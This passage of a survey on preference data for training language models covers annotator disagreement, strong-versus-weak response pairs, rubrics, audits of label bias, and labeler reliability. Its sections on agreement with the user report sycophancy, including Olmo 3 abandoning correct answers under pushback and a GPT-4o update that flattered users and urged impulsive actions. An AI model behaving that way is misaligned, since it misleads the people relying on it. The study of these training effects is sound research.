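More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. They could search the web to check facts but were not allowed to use language models. Some contractors elsewhere have secretly broken such a rule. After filtering, agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.89.

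The company that hires the labelers may affect how strong a preference they report. Labelers from the contractor that covered the first three subsets mostly called one response "better", while those from the contractor that covered the multilingual subset more often said "slightly better". Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the contractors trained their labelers differently, though easier multilingual prompts could also explain the gap.

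Their best reward models scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about ten points above the previous best results on these two harder successors to RewardBench. Specialist labels can therefore train strong reward models, but nobody tested whether labels from an AI judge on the same prompts would have done worse.

### Five public datasets compared

Developers who use DPO care more about the resulting policy than about reward-model scores. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained the same models on five public datasets with identical settings. They also scored every pair with an independent reward model. In four of the datasets, including UltraFeedback and Nvidia's human-labelled HelpSteer data, the recorded winner scored higher only 70% to 80% of the time. The rate was higher in the fifth, which covers only code, where faults are easier to see.

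The other 20% to 30% aren't necessarily errors. Human labelers in the early projects agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward model also makes mistakes, and its scores for the two responses in a HelpSteer pair were often nearly equal.

Djuhera and colleagues then built a mixture called UltraMix. Their first version kept pairs with a well-written prompt and a chosen response that the reward model scored highly and above the rejected one. A Llama model trained on these 170,000 pairs averaged 54.2 over 14 benchmarks, against 54.0 with Tülu 3's data, the best of the five. Adding 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs raised the average to 55.4, and another 3,000 general questions and reasoning problems, some with less polished prompts, raised it to 56.0. Much of the gain came from restoring kinds of task that the first filter had thinned out. The final mixture was 30% smaller than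 Tülu 3's dataset and gave better results on all eight models tested.

Nvidia's data gave the smallest average gain on three of the eight models, including a rise from 56.6 to 57.0 on a Qwen model. This is weak evidence about the value of human labels, because the dataset is much smaller than the others and Nvidia designed it for training reward models.

### Pairs from a strong model and a weak one

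By 2025 some developers had stopped using a judge. In delta learning, a stronger model writes every chosen response and a weaker model writes every rejected one. Nobody checks individual pairs, so some will have a rejected response that is better than the chosen one.

Geng and colleagues showed that the chosen responses need not be good. In a small experiment, DPO moved a model's heading count in the direction of the difference between the paired responses, past the numbers in the examples. The model initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but using DPO to prefer three headings over two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

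They then replaced Tülu 3's preference data with pairs of responses, one from a 3-billion-parameter model and one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model matched Tülu 3's average score on 11 benchmarks without being trained on GPT-4o's labels.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used the method at larger scale in *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute's family of models with public training data. They paired responses from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B with responses from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. Training Olmo's reasoning model to imitate more of the larger model's reasoning made it worse, but training it to prefer that reasoning to the smaller model's helped. For the version that answers directly, they mixed these pairs with others that GPT-4.1 had judged. Their first attempt at the judged pairs, with a newer judge and better response models, gave worse results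 than their older dataset. They suspected that all the responses were now too good to provide much contrast. Results improved when they included weak models in every set of responses and rejected the worst response, which Zephyr's makers had avoided doing.

The strong model also wrote longer responses. To limit length bias, Ettinger and colleagues removed chat pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens. Other differences between the two models are harder to spot than length.

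The Bradley-Terry model shows why they matter. Given one response from each model, the odds of which model wrote which depend on how much likelier each response is under the strong model than under the weak one. The score that best explains the labels is therefore

```
r(y) = log(strong(y) / weak(y))
```

where strong(y) and weak(y) are the two models' probabilities of writing response y. The score rewards anything typical of the strong model and untypical of the weak one, including its faults.

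Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found such a fault in Olmo 3. After a model answered a factual question correctly, they objected with remarks such as "That's wrong!" The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Qwen3 32B did so 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Training on the strong-over-weak pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected responses produced a rate of 0.6%.

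The dataset contained no visible examples of the behavior. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and those users were asking for legitimate updates. Removing up to 60,000 suspect pairs had little effect. The GPT-4.1-judged pairs caused less than half of the increase, probably because their chosen responses came from many models. Dropping the judge made the inherited bias worse in this case.

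Training on these pairs doesn't always improve results. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports tests using pairs with a chosen response from Qwen3 4B or 32B and a rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, which changed average benchmark results by about -1% to +1.6%. Some of these tests used a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, so the larger gains in Olmo 3 may depend on the model being trained as well as on the pairs.

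### Checkable answers and rubrics

Some tasks don't require preference data. A program can compare a mathematical result with the known answer or run tests on code, and reinforcement learning can use the outcome as the reward. Olmo 3 had this kind of training after DPO. On MATH, a set of competition problems, DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter direct-answer model's score from 65.1 to 79.6, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 87.3. On AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended chat, DPO raised the model's score from 21.8 to 43.3, and reinforcement learning lowered it slightly to 40.9.

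Training without preference pairs still depends on contrast between responses. The policy generates several responses to each prompt and learns from the differences in their rewards. Ettinger and colleagues discarded any group whose responses all earned the same reward, because it provided no training signal.

A rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, extends the idea to requests that are only partly checkable. For the question about Australia's capital, a rubric might give three points for naming Canberra and two for mentioning the rivalry, and deduct one for a false date. Response A would get 5, B would get 4, C would get 3 and D would get 0. These scores can be used directly as rewards. An AI judge usually has to apply the rubric, but it decides several narrow questions instead of one broad one. However, someone must write the criteria, and a quality missing from the list earns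 no points.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues cite storytelling as an example of a task where rules can't judge quality, since what makes a story's pace and plot engaging is a matter of taste. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning included general chat as well as mathematics and code, and a language model still scored the chat responses.

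## What audits found in the labels, 2023 to 2026

The standard losses treat disagreement between labelers as chance. Researchers who went back to the individual votes found that much of it isn't.

### Why labelers disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the separate votes behind two datasets. Four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref. For Nvidia's HelpSteer2, the researchers restored the disputed samples that Nvidia had left out. They counted a pair as disputed if labelers favored different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were disputed.

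They then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings in a comparison of two hot pots | 20% | 32% |
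| Unclear request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": describe one or act as one | 20% | 22% |
| Taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a loaded question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
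| Answer or refuse | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Model's abilities | A garbled sum that one model wouldn't attempt | 4% | 4% |
| Errors | An answer that names the wrong algorithm | 14% | 24% |

The percentages are rough, because researchers coding the same pairs agreed only moderately (kappa 0.59 and 0.58). But errors contributed to at most a quarter of the disagreements. Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. This complicates the usual account of length bias, because labelers favor longer responses on average but vary widely in how much they want to read.

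Reward model scores mostly don't reflect these splits among labelers. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between each model's scores for the two responses. For a model trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, the gap was 1.57 points when labelers agreed and 1.34 points when they had strong preferences in both directions. Skywork, a larger public reward model, gave the higher-scored response an 84% chance of winning on pairs where labelers agreed and a 76% chance on pairs that most labelers had called a tie.

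Training on every vote instead of just the majority shrank the gaps, but the models still treated disputed pairs much like agreed ones. The researchers had more success with reward models that predict a range of scores for each response, where a wide range indicates a divisive response. These models beat standard ones by 0.16 at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

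### Agreement with the user

Labelers can also share a preference that developers don't want. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for one in the helpfulness half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Sycophancy means seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a user's mistake. GPT-4 compared the responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and whether a response matched the user's views. The researchers then fitted a weight w to each feature f:

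```
P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(w_1 * f_1 + ... + w_23 * f_23)

where f = 1 if A has more of the feature, -1 if B does, 0 if neither
```

The formula predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Even the strongest feature raised a response's chance of winning only from 50% to about 56% (a weight of 0.24). Labelers also rewarded truthfulness, so when the user was wrong, the data favored both agreeing with the user and being truthful.

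This analysis did not establish how often the user was right, in which case agreeing is correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to assess both the user's claim and how far each response went along with it. The study covered HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a public website where visitors vote between two models' replies. For Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four responses.

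| Dataset | Chosen response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The tilt toward agreement is modest in the first two and almost absent in the third. In HH-RLHF, it was larger when the user had made a valid factual claim (14.5 points) than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter (3.4 points). Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data give only weak support to the idea that labelers teach models to flatter. Their Chatbot Arena results fit that conclusion less well. When users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, the gap in favor of the more agreeable reply was 23.4 points, one of the largest in the study. On the same kind of claim, Community Alignment's labelers slightly preferred the less agreeable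 reply. The choice of labelers and the instructions they receive seem to matter more than any general human preference for flattery.

A small bias in the labels can still matter once a developer optimizes for it. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them toward impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favor agreeable replies. OpenAI believed this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it because users in a small trial liked it.

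A thumbs-up rates one reply on its own, so the case is only indirect evidence about preference pairs. OpenAI also called its diagnosis an early assessment and thought newer training data and changes to memory might have contributed.

### Finding preferences nobody thought to look for

Sharma and colleagues could detect only the 23 features they had chosen in advance. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues removed that limit by having a language model guess the rule behind each choice, such as "select the more polite output". They kept the rules that best helped a model reproduce the original choices.

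Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, started from the responses instead. They converted both responses in each pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracted one from the other. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, to express each difference through 32 features, about four of which were active for a typical pair.

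At that stage a feature is only a number, so a language model read five pairs in which the feature was strong and described how the responses differed, for example "uses emojis". A second model applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers dropped any feature whose description didn't fit. They then estimated how much each remaining feature changed a response's chance of winning against the other, holding their difference in length constant.

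Only this last step uses the labels, so a developer can run the earlier ones before paying any labelers, to check whether the responses differ in the ways that matter. For example, if every response to a question about abortion is equally neutral, votes can't show whether people want neutrality.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. In predicting which response was preferred, the features achieved about two thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. Among 5,000 choices in Community Alignment that came with a written explanation, at least one active feature matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

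LMArena voters' strongest preference was against refusals, which lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of the refused requests were toxic, and voters overwhelmingly chose the response that complied. HH-RLHF's workers preferred the opposite, and complying with violent or illegal requests lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 points. Jokes raised that chance on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets, so the labels can contradict one another.

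Some preferences would mislead a reward model even though the labelers had a sensible reason for them. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability put a response at a 34-point disadvantage. The examples suggest that people had asked about something else and found the topic irrelevant. Hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the labelers described themselves as politically center or left. A reward model could learn to penalize the topic even when someone asks about it.

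To test a repair, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the safe response for 8.9% of the safety questions on RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. A model trained after the swap did so for 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other skills.

Many of those voters probably meant what they clicked, so "cleaning" is the wrong word for the edit. The researchers replaced the voters' preference with a safety policy, which a developer may have good reason to do. With the swapped votes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points on LMArena's chess-style rating scale and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

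### Would the same person choose the same way again?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labelers wouldn't give the same answer the next day. Even a detailed account of what labelers prefer assumes that they would. Their argument draws on sixty years of survey research in which people gave opinions they didn't hold, or made them up on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind.

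Testing this requires the same person to judge the same thing twice, which most preference datasets don't allow, so Ghafouri and colleagues used two collections of ratings. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the replies on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100.

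One person in PRISM rated the same exchange, "Hello" answered by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Among 683 pairs of very similar items, each pair rated by one person, 19.9% had scores that differed by 15 points or more. An appendix gives about 55% for a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, so the figure depends heavily on which pairs are included.

To look for causes, the researchers narrowed these cases to 44 in which the prompt, response and model were all identical:

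| Suspected cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | The greeting above |
| A preference made up on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or carelessness | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

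These counts can't show how common each cause is among ratings in general, because they cover only inconsistent ratings. The researchers also assigned causes partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly care about the content, which helps explain why all the greetings ended up in the first group. Context could also explain the inconsistent scores for greetings, since PRISM showed people up to four replies at the start of a conversation, and a plain greeting may deserve a lower score beside a warmer one.

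PluriHarms had no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues checked raters' consistency by comparing their ratings of prompts that the team considered equivalent. One person rated a request for ways around a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0. Across these pairs, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

They also report that removing the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. Their appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five labelers per prompt. Using only the more consistent half changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed 11. The total is 28, or 18.7%, which may be where the 18.6% figure comes from.

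The consistency measure also has a weakness. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one subject, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random prompts. But Li and colleagues deliberately included requests of very different severity, with nearly two thirds near the middle of the scale, so someone who separates mild from serious requests about self-harm can appear less consistent than someone who reacts to the subject alone. This may partly explain why the "consistent" half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average.

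Ratings are less stable than choices. If a labeler is in a generous mood and scores every response 20 points higher, the ranking of any two responses stays the same. OpenAI's researchers stopped using ratings in 2019 partly because labelers' standards changed over time. It remains untested here how often people reverse a choice between two responses.

Ghafouri and colleagues consider one objection that a richer statistical model, with a separate error rate for each labeler, could account for the inconsistency. They accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning. But they argue that a developer should discard answers with no preference behind them and rewrite questions whose wording sways people, and that an error rate doesn't distinguish the two cases.

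Others expect mistakes to average out over large datasets. The researchers reply that only random mistakes do, and they believe the PluriHarms ratings lean toward leniency. This argument depends on the contested measure of consistency. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that filtering labelers this way produces a better reward model. In OpenAI's summarization project, leaving out labelers with poor agreement had made no difference.

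Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention, the simplest explanation for the inconsistencies, because the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and vary with wording and content. Inattention could still account for some of them, since a bored labeler may be most careless on greetings.

### Who is labelling

Commercial labelling is mostly hidden from outside researchers. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, describes how hundreds of contractors review real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They read a user's prompt, summarize what the user wants, then rate and critique a set of responses. Their instructions are to discourage sycophancy and responses in which ChatGPT presents itself as human. OpenAI removes usernames and tries to filter out personal details, but acknowledges that some get through.

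Contractors are not allowed to use AI for this work. A second report by Cox (2026), *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quoted a contractor who saw colleagues use it "all the time" and lose their jobs for it. Another admitted using AI and shared a termination letter that cited the "authenticity" of the work. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. They are not allowed to use detection software because, according to the instructions, it is unreliable.

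A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, described choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst. Mercor, which had employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, replied that its contracts forbid using language models, that it invests in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

This testimony comes from a handful of anonymous people and doesn't establish how common these behaviors are, but we can estimate the damage from random or reversed votes. Suppose again that 84% of careful labelers prefer A, for a score gap of 1.66. If one labeler in ten chooses at random, A's share falls to 80.6% and the gap to 1.42. If those labelers instead always vote against their own preferences, the share falls to 77.2% and the gap to 1.22. A still wins comfortably in both cases. Secret use of AI is harder to offset with other labels,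 because labelers who consult the same chatbot will share its biases.

### Proposed checks

The cheapest proposal is to ask labelers the same question twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each labeler's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeats would expose people who answer at random and help distinguish random variation from actual preferences. Developers can't easily screen for consistency in advance, because age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of the differences in consistency between labelers.

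Repeating comparisons won't detect a labeler who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer means "informative". To address this, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend concrete criteria with examples, and interviews about how people understand them. They also suggest an "unsure" option, so that labelers with no preference don't have to invent one.

A company can't ask its ordinary users to repeat their votes. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing each user one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Attentive users should pick the stronger model's response more often, while careless ones should pick it half the time:

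```
P(user picks stronger model) = 1/2 + a * (m - 1/2)
```

Here m is how often a fully attentive user picks the stronger model, which the company can estimate from a few dozen expert judgments, and a is the user's attentiveness from 0 to 1. If m is 0.7 and someone picks the stronger model 60% of the time, a is 0.5. The company then trains only on labels from users whose a is above some threshold.

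Occasional users are hard to assess this way because someone who picks at random has a one-in-four chance of choosing the stronger model at least 12 times out of 20. The formula also can't distinguish a careless user from a careful one who prefers the weaker model's style, so strict filtering could remove minority preferences along with careless votes.

Neither check would remove a preference that attentive people share and express consistently, such as LMArena voters' preference against refusals. To address the preference for agreement with users, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend sorting pairs by whether the user's claim was valid, then reweighting them before training so that the data don't reward agreement when the user needed correcting.
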